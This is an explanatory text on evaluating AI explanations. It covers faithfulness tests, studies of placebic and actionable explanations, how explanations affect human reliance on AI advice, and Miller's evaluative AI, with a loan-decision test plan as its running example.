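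A faulty program can also affect more people than a prejudiced loan officer can. The officer handles a limited number of applications, and a refused applicant can try another branch, whereas a program may handle every application the bank receives. Several lenders may buy scores from the same company, so an applicant could meet the same fault at each of them. The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that some situations justify holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people.

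Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate what a bank tells the applicant from what somebody checks. Zerilli and colleagues are persuasive that the letter to the applicant should give ordinary reasons, and the CJEU likewise rejected a description of every step as an explanation. But a letter that gives ordinary reasons can still be false, and a bank that can easily test it should do so. The fact that human decisions are also opaque is a poor excuse for skipping the test. If anything, it is a reason to check loan officers' decisions more carefully too.

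### Predicting, rationalising and explaining

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, responds similarly to the point that people rationalise too. Psychologists treat people's reports about themselves as data whose worth depends on how they were obtained, and Wang wants researchers to be as careful with language models.

The paper is about using LLMs to explain *people's* decisions. It distinguishes three claims that researchers often treat as one. The table applies them to an LLM that studies a loan officer's past decisions.

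| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The LLM foresees which applications she will refuse. | Accurate predictions of decisions it has not seen |
| Rationale | It writes, "She was worried about the debt." | Readers or experts find the account plausible and informative |
| Explanation | Her worry about debt is what led her to refuse. | Tests that link the account to what produced the decision and rule out mere rationalisation |

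Establishing the first two claims does not establish the third. One program could predict the officer's decisions from patterns in her files, and another could attach a sensible reason to each prediction. Together they would be accurate and convincing without having identified why she refused anyone. Wang allows for an intermediate level, at which an LLM suggests a cause worth testing.

To claim an explanation, researchers should meet four requirements.

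1. *State the target.* They must say what the account is supposed to be right about, such as a preference, a rule of thumb or what the person paid attention to.
2. *Rule out weaker rivals.* A program that only invents reasons after the fact should fail the test that the proposed explanation passes.
3. *Use evidence that suits the target.* Eye movements may help with a claim about attention but not with one about moral principles.
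4. *Limit the claim.* Success with one task and one group of people does not show that LLMs explain decisions in general.

Wang's main example is gambling. Suppose an LLM predicts that people will turn down a coin flip that could win or lose them €10, and explains that they are especially sensitive to losses. They might instead dislike risk of any kind, which would lead to the same choice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could offer people a choice between €10 for certain and a coin flip for €20 or nothing. Nobody can lose money on this flip, so of the two, only a general dislike of risk gives people a reason to avoid it.

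Wang offers no experiments and sets no numerical thresholds, arguing that different decisions need different tests. Researchers must therefore choose which rival explanations to rule out, and if they choose too leniently, they could accept weak evidence. The three claims are also useful for decisions made by machines, where evidence for an explanation is often easier to get. A bank, for example, can rerun its program.

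One test Wang suggests is to swap the outcome. Researchers could tell the LLM that the officer approved an application she had refused, and ask why. If it explains the approval as fluently as it explained the refusal, its fluency is not evidence that it knew her reasons. The same was true of the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had not chosen.

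## Testing whether an explanation is true and whether it helps

The seller of an explanation system may claim that its explanations are faithful, that people understand them, that people like them, or that people decide better with them. Each of these can be true while the others are false. A bank considering the system should therefore ask which claims the seller is making and test each one separately.

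| Claim | Test | Compare with | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | Remove the cited features and rerun the model | Removing the same number of features at random | The decision changes no more often than with random features |
| | Randomise the model's weights and explain again | The explanation of the trained model | The explanation hardly changes |
| People understand the system | Have people predict its decisions on new inputs | People who saw no explanation | Their predictions are no more accurate |
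| People like the explanation | Have people rate it | People who read an empty explanation | They rate it no higher |
| People decide better | Count correct decisions, separately for right and wrong advice | People who saw the advice without an explanation | Accuracy does not rise, or people accept more wrong advice |

An empty explanation, or *placebic explanation*, is text that sounds like an explanation but contains no new information. The name comes from the placebo pills used in drug trials.

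Researchers seldom run the tests that need people. Suh and colleagues found a human study in only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainability (0.7%). They used a keyword search to pick out 253 papers and read these by hand; 128 had a human study, 109 did not and 16 were off topic. The true share is probably higher, because such a search misses some user studies and because some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a test on ordinary users. But Suh and colleagues point out that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

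Thirteen of the 128 studies also did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable, which tests only whether they liked it.

### Removing the cited features

If an explanation names the features that produced a decision, changing those features should often change the decision. A model usually needs a value for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value, for example with one drawn at random from other cases. Conversely, keeping the cited features and replacing all the others should leave the decision unchanged.

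For the refused loan applicant, we can work out the results exactly. Here each replaced input is equally likely to take either value.

| Inputs cited | Approved after replacing the cited inputs | Still refused after replacing the others |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 75% | 100% |
| Clean history, long employment | 0% | 25% |
| Average of all five pairs other than income and debt | 25% | 60% |

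The true explanation does much better than the average of the other pairs, and the false one does worse. But the test has at least four flaws.

Used alone, the removal test can wrongly reject an explanation when a decision has backup reasons. Carla, the applicant with a bad payment history, low income and high debt, would still be refused if we replaced only her history, so the test would reject "You have a bad payment history". The reverse test corrects this mistake by keeping her bad history and changing the other three inputs. The rule refuses her whatever their values, so the explanation passes.

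The choice of replacement values can affect how good an explanation looks. Suppose we draw them from the realistic population, in which 20% of applicants have high income and 90% have low debt. Replacing the refused applicant's income then leads to approval 20% of the time, and replacing their debt does so 90% of the time. An explanation that cites the debt will look much better than one that cites the income, although changing either would have been enough for approval.

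Removing words or pixels to test an explanation can produce an input unlike any the model saw in training, such as a sentence with gaps or a photograph with grey patches. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be the gap rather than the missing information. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining image classifiers on pictures without the pixels that the explanations had marked as important. Several common attribution methods then did no better than choosing pixels at random. But retraining produces a different model, which can learn to use features that the original ignored.

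A removal test can be circular. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a family of attribution methods that score words by deleting, masking or replacing them and measuring how the output changes. A removal test makes nearly the same measurement, so these methods have an advantage in it, and the test may show only that two similar calculations agree.

Removing features one at a time can also miss combinations. In an example from the same thesis, a fact-checking model compares a claim with a piece of evidence, and the name "Rodney" appears in both. Scoring each word separately does not capture the importance of the match. A tester should therefore remove words together as well as separately.

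### Randomising the weights

A neural network's weights hold what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change an explanation of what the network does. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 on methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some popular methods produced almost the same picture as before, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects. Such a picture looks sensible to a person but cannot show what the network learned.

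The loan rule has no weights, but we can replace it with a different rule. Suppose the new rule approves anyone with a clean history and a high income, and ignores everything else. It still refuses our applicant, but only because of the low income. If the explainer still produces "Your income is low and your debt is high", it is not using the rule.

This test takes little compute and is good at catching explainers whose output doesn't depend on the model. But passing it is only weak evidence that an explainer is faithful, because one that highlights pixels at random also gives a different picture each time and so passes.

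A failure can also mislead. Some methods multiply the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's brightness, so black pixels, which have a brightness of zero, always score zero. The shape of a white digit on a black background therefore stays visible whatever the weights are, even if the scores inside it have changed completely. The tester needs to compare those scores as well as the overall look of the two pictures.

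Randomising the weights can't test a language model's self-explanations, because a model with random weights writes gibberish. The tester instead has to change the input and check whether the model behaves as its explanation implied.

### Predicting new decisions

To test understanding, researchers show people some decisions with explanations, take the explanations away, and ask them to predict what the system would decide in new cases. A control group sees the same decisions without explanations, since people can learn a lot from examples alone. Normalized Simulatability Gain applies the same idea using language models instead of people.

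The loan rule refuses 11 of the 16 possible applications, so someone who has understood nothing can score 69% by always answering "refused". The new cases in the test should therefore contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals. They should also include some decisions that most people would disagree with. Otherwise participants can do well by giving their own opinion, without knowing what the system does.

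Testing people after they lose the AI's help can reveal harm that counting their correct answers with that help would miss. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people on the effects of correct AI advice paired with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse when they later had to work without the AI.

Because such studies are slow and expensive, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether AI models can stand in for human participants. In one of its text tasks, the models were so accurate without explanations that there was little room for improvement. AI stand-ins may help find confusing questions before a study begins, but a good result with them does not show that an applicant would understand the letter.

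### Why satisfaction misleads

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons is a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one (the researcher was in a rush), and some heard an empty, or "placebic", one (the researcher had to make copies). The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large otherwise. The table shows how many people agreed.

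| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Placebic | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people pay little attention to a reason unless something prompts them to. A volunteer rating explanations in an online survey has much less at stake than someone whose bank has refused them a loan, and so less reason to read carefully. Surveys may therefore make empty explanations look better than they would in real use.

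Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested placebic explanations from an AI system in *Beyond Satisfaction*. The 189 participants, split into three equal groups, had to choose the age at which people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to get the most money over their lives. In each of ten practice problems, they chose an age and then saw the best answer. Two of the three groups also read an explanation.

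For someone who should wait until 70 to file, the placebic explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The *actionable* explanation was that the person would live a long time, so a later start would bring higher monthly payments. Participants could apply that reasoning to other people. Everyone then did ten more problems without explanations, for bonus pay.

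| Group | Average error in practice, in years | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). But the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent and did not differ significantly in how helpful they found its explanations. The bank could not have learned from a satisfaction survey which explanations taught people anything.

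The actionable group's advantage over the group without explanations is less clear. Its bonuses were significantly higher (p = 0.036), but its errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). The abstract's claim that the actionable group beat both other groups on objective measures is therefore too strong. If the study had included only the actionable group and the group without explanations, the researchers could not have been sure that the explanations helped.

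Participants who did better on the test also gave higher ratings to the practice section and to the explanations' helpfulness. This may be because they filled in the survey after seeing their results, and people who have just earned a good bonus are likely to rate the earlier parts of a study more favorably. Researchers can avoid this bias by asking for ratings before the test.

An earlier chess study by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), found a similar pattern. People who had received actionable explanations solved puzzles better than those who had received placebic ones, but the two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly.

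Neither study found that placebic explanations were significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so Langer's result does not carry over completely. Real explanations can even lower satisfaction. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactual ones or no explanation.

The Ms. Pac-Man study showed that people's ratings of their own understanding have the same weakness. Winikoff's experiment had no placebic group, so it could not show whether the content of the explanations or their mere presence affected trust.

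### Whether people decide better

An AI system's advice can improve people's decisions even if its explanations add nothing. A test of the explanations should therefore include a control group that sees the same advice without them.

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 33 studies in which people had to classify something. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with people who had the advice alone, the difference was 0.09 standard deviations.

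Even that figure may be too high, because explanations improved performance by only 0.05 standard deviations (not significant) in studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Single studies can show otherwise, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* draws on one in which similar examples were the only explanations that improved people's overall performance.

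Results also vary widely around the average. According to *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 medical studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. In an experiment with 4,302 people without medical training, explanations made participants better at classifying radiology reports as normal or abnormal (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*).

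Haag's analysis measures only accuracy, which can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that separates accuracy from reliance on the AI. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also read explanations of the advice.

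| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations significantly increased acceptance of correct advice, but they did not help people reject wrong advice. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points because people accepted more advice and most of it was right. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by about one point. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice, but even the best group, which also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical data, scored 66.9%.

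Persuasive explanations can make people rely more on an AI without making their decisions more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and people took longer to decide. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* reports an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose the explanation its staff liked best could therefore be choosing the one that made them worst at catching the AI's errors.

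People may need to find out when the AI was wrong before explanations can help them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they got both, it did 0.30 better, but the uncertainty range includes no difference.

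These figures use the better of the person and the AI as the baseline, not the same advice unexplained, so they do not show that explanations are harmful without feedback. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them varied it at random, so other differences between the studies could account for the results. Lenders would also find feedback hard to provide, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

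### A test plan for the loan system

Suppose the bank wants to give explanations both to refused applicants and to the loan officers who review the system's recommendations. It could test the explanations as follows.

1. *Write down what would count as failure.* The bank should do this before collecting any data, so that it can't pick out a favourable result afterwards.

2. *Check faithfulness by computer.* The rule refuses 11 combinations of inputs. For each one, a program generates the letter, makes every change that the letter says would lead to approval, and reruns the rule. A single wrong letter is a failure. The program then swaps in a different rule and checks that the letters change to match it. For a credit model too complex to check exhaustively, the bank would use the removal test on a large sample, with randomly chosen features as the control.

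3. *Write three versions of the letter.* In a fact-checking study, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave their control group a text that only restated the AI's verdict and how certain it was. The bank's placebic letter can work in the same way, and should be about as long as the real one. Everyone also sees the application form with the four inputs.

| Group | Letter |
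|---|---|
| No explanation | "We have refused your application." |
| Placebic | "We have refused your application because the details on your form did not meet our conditions for a loan. We looked at your payment history, income, debt and employment and considered them together before reaching this decision." |
| Real | "We have refused your application because your income is low and your debt is high. We would have approved it with a clean history and high income, or with a clean history, low debt and long employment." |

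4. *Ask for ratings.* Members of the public, assigned to the groups at random, rate their letter before they take any test. If the real letter scores no higher than the placebic one, the bank cannot claim that people like it for its content. It should not drop the letter for that reason alone.

5. *Test understanding.* The same people then put the letter away and predict the decision on ten new applications. Five are the combinations that the rule approves. The five refusals include one with low debt but short employment, and one with a bad history but everything else in the applicant's favour. Someone who always gives the same answer scores five, and a reader who fully understood the real letter would score ten. The real letter fails if its group does no better than both of the others.

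6. *Test decisions with loan officers.* They need cases in which the system is wrong for a reason they could discover. In four of 16 applications, the system could have recorded the applicant's debt as high when the attached documents show that it is low. The real explanation cites the high debt, which gives the officer a chance to notice the mismatch. One group sees only the recommendation, another also gets a placebic explanation, and a third gets the real one. A fourth group could work without the system, to show whether its recommendations help at all.

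7. *Make sure that officers use the system.* In Warren and colleagues' trial runs, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The bank could ask officers whether to accept each recommendation or send it for a full check.

8. *Count right and wrong recommendations separately.* The real explanation passes if officers reject more of the four wrong recommendations than both other groups do, without rejecting more of the 12 right ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation has only made them more compliant.

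The bank could also have each officer decide three times: first alone, then after seeing the recommendation, and again after reading the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar staged design to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. This design needs fewer people than separate groups do, but it is less like ordinary work, and an officer who has already committed to an answer may read the recommendation more critically than usual.

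A test needs more participants to detect a smaller effect. With 60 people in each group, the car-price trial could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about six percentage points between groups. Haag's average effect would be about one point in that trial, and detecting it would take roughly 1,900 people per group, more loan officers than most banks could find. If a small test shows no difference, the bank can rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

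If the letter passes when tested with the public but fails with the officers, the bank could send it to applicants, who need to know what to change, but not show it to the officers until a new version helps them catch errors.

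## Giving evidence for and against instead of defending a recommendation

The loan officers in the test plan had to accept or reject a recommendation that came with an explanation. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that for many decisions this is the wrong task to give people. They tend to accept or ignore the advice without weighing the evidence. Adding an explanation often changes little, because many people don't examine it closely.

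Miller compares two hypothetical friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you which decision they think is right, even when they are unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you plan to do, tells you what counts for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, all but three preferred Prudence. This was an informal poll about hypothetical friends, and Miller expects people to like real tools that work like Prudence less, because they take more effort to use.

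### Explaining the case instead of the advice

A loan officer who gets a recommendation has to judge both whether the applicant will repay and whether the system's advice is sound. An explanation of the recommendation mainly helps her judge the advice. Even a contrastive explanation gives only reasons for choosing the recommended option over the others. If the system recommends refusal and the officer is inclined to approve, she learns nothing about why approval might be a good decision.

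In *evaluative AI*, Miller's alternative, the person names a hypothesis and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The officer could name the hypothesis that the refused applicant will repay. The system might then list the applicant's clean history and long employment as evidence for it, and the low income and high debt as evidence against it. Long employment made no difference to the refusal, but it may be good evidence about repayment.

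The system can also shorten the list of hypotheses without recommending one. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then look at the other two diagnoses.

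The evidence against a hypothesis matters because people easily fixate on one answer. Miller cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller designed evaluative AI to support this process, a form of abductive reasoning (working back from observations to a likely cause).

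### Weight of evidence

To build such a system, a programmer needs a way to calculate how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use *weight of evidence*, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good described. It is the logarithm of how much likelier a finding is under the hypothesis than under its rival:

*weight = log [ P(finding | hypothesis) / P(finding | rival) ]*

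A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the finding makes no difference.

Suppose a doctor thinks a lesion is either a basal cell carcinoma or a harmless keratosis. The lesion sometimes bleeds, and it itches. The table uses invented figures and base-2 logarithms, so each point doubles or halves the odds.

| Finding | Share of carcinomas | Share of keratoses | Ratio | Weight for carcinoma |
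|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds | 40% | 10% | 4 | +2 |
| Itches | 15% | 30% | 1/2 | −1 |
| Total | | | 2 | +1 |

Together, the findings double the odds of carcinoma, but it may still be the less likely diagnosis. If one in five such lesions is a carcinoma, the odds were 1 to 4 before the findings and are 1 to 2 after them, a probability of one in three. Le and colleagues point out that choosing the hypothesis with the highest total works only if all the hypotheses were equally likely to begin with. The total also leaves out the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. A one-in-three chance of cancer is a good reason to take a biopsy, even though the lesion is probably harmless.

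Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent once we know the diagnosis. Suppose every lesion that bleeds also has a scab, and no other lesion does. The scab then also gets a weight of +2, which raises the total to +3. The calculated probability of carcinoma doubles to two in three, although the scab adds no information.

When there are more than two hypotheses, a hypothesis is compared with all the others combined. Le and colleagues also suggest letting experts adjust the weights. For example, a doctor who knows that dense hair in a photograph is irrelevant could set its weight to zero.

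*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version for skin lesions. The user uploads an image and selects one of seven diagnoses, and the tool shows the features it found and how strongly each counts for or against that diagnosis. With one type of network, the versions using weight of evidence scored 79.5 and 80.6 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 80.3 for the original network, so providing the evidence reduced accuracy little, if at all. The researchers did not test whether the tool helped doctors. In one version the features have only numbers and example images, not names, so a doctor would have to work out what "Feature 3" means before she could weigh it.

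Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, count only a handful of attempts to build evaluative AI. They propose replacing the simple sum with a network of arguments that support or attack each other. A cough could then support a diagnosis of pneumonia, which could support a treatment, and the user could challenge any link. The system would also rank the hypotheses. Yin and colleagues do not intend the ranking as a final decision, but a hurried doctor might well treat the top entry as a recommendation.

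### The house-price experiments

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, using six facts such as age and location. They divided 100 points between the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, and each group saw different information from the same model. The model's prediction was wrong for half the houses.

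| Information shown | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its weights | 0.290 | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same weights, recommendation hidden | 0.295 | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| Weights for all three prices, no recommendation | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

The *Brier score* measures the errors in people's stated probabilities, so lower is better. People score better if they are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. The group that saw evidence for all three prices did significantly better than the other two and took no longer. Its members followed far fewer wrong predictions than the recommendation group did, but rejected slightly more right ones.

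This trade-off was favourable partly because the model was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, hiding the recommendation would prevent at most two wrong answers per 100 houses and cause about six. Under the same assumption, showing the recommendation would produce more correct answers than hiding it whenever the model's accuracy was above roughly 76%. People would probably respond differently to a better model, so the 76% figure is only a rough guide, but the result may not hold for accurate systems.

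In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. On ten of the 12 houses, participants who saw evidence for every price used the evidence more than the other groups did. They also noticed when two prices had similar support. But presenting the evidence well did not prevent mistakes when the evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and everyone chose it, although the correct answer was high.

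The experiments tested only part of Miller's proposal. The researchers fixed the three hypotheses in advance, so participants did not have to think of any themselves. The participants were also laypeople judging house prices, not experts making decisions for which they were responsible.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication used a different task. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People exploring the evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

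Benk and Miller did find a difference in how much evidence people required. Those who received recommendations were more inclined to say that a theme was present, whether or not it was. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people working alone. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because accuracy figures do not show it. People working alone were strongly inclined to say that there was no theme, so the recommendations made people's judgements more balanced. Whether the shift does harm depends on the decision. Being more inclined to say yes would be dangerous when identifying a criminal suspect but might be welcome when screening for cancer.

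In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other providers a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no AI, an AI summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions. The summary plus a recommendation did, raising the odds of a correct decision by 80%, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. But the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant, so the study does not establish that the recommendation caused the improvement. The summary also lacked the evidence for and against each option that evaluative AI would give.

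Explaining a recommendation can also work well when people can check the argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested people on logic questions from an American law school entrance exam, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%. The group with explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for the group without them. Each group had only 20 people, and similar explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles, but the result is evidence that recommending and explaining can help people think.

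### What clinicians asked for

Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants and saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment.

The developers expected the clinicians to want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP and LIME, but when asked, the clinicians could not say what they needed. The developers then showed them the risk score alone and waited for questions. For the second infant, the score was 1%, but the clinicians had seen slightly worrying signs. One of them asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video, to find out if she and the model were "thinking alike".

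The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a few seconds of video together, so they added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. The clinicians could then replay the high-risk moments and judge for themselves. The third infant had a risk score of 8%, and the graph was highest near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own.

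The eighth infant was a harder test, because the tool predicted a 76% risk but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. One clinician first thought she had missed something. She rewatched the video and did a further assessment, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as support for evaluative AI, since the clinicians wanted to compare the prediction with their own judgement. But the tool gave them a single risk score, not evidence for and against competing diagnoses. The graph showed when the predicted risk rose but didn't explain why. The clinicians themselves identified the clenched fist as the reason, and the model may have responded to something else in those seconds. The study shows what won these clinicians' trust, but nine infants are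 too few to show whether the tool improved their decisions.

Clinicians in other studies have asked for different things. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), one intensive-care doctor was uncomfortable with a system recommending an action and preferred to see the data before deciding. But in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some physicians found it frustrating to get opposing suggestions with similar confidence. Another display listed treatments to avoid, and 23 participants said they would rather see what to do.

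### Costs and suitable decisions

Weighing several hypotheses takes more effort than checking one answer. It took much longer in the word task, though not in the house-price experiment. Miller also acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. But in a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about two-thirds of participants opened every evidence document, and people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. The documents were easy to open beside each claim, though, and a busy loan officer may be less diligent.

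Evaluative AI doesn't help when a system acts alone, because nobody is there to weigh the evidence. It also doesn't replace the explanation owed to the person affected. If a loan officer considers the evidence on both sides and refuses a loan, the applicant can still ask why. The bank then has to rely on the officer's own account, because a person made the decision and there is no program to rerun.

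Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. His advice and the later experiments suggest the following choices.

| Situation | Suitable support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program decides thousands of loan applications by itself | An explanation of each decision | No person weighs the evidence. |
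| A loan officer decides a few difficult applications | Evidence for and against approval | She has time and is responsible for the result. |
| A trauma team has minutes to act | A summary with a recommendation | This combination improved decisions in the trauma experiment. |
| A person can check the system's argument step by step | A recommendation with its reasoning | Explanations helped people find errors in the logic questions. |
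| The system is much more accurate than the person | A recommendation, with the evidence available | Hiding it could cost more correct answers than it saves. |

The case for giving loan officers evidence for and against approving a loan rests mostly on Miller's argument and one experiment with laypeople. Before adopting this approach, a bank should compare it with ordinary recommendations on its own loan applications, and count the good loans its officers refuse as well as the bad ones they approve.
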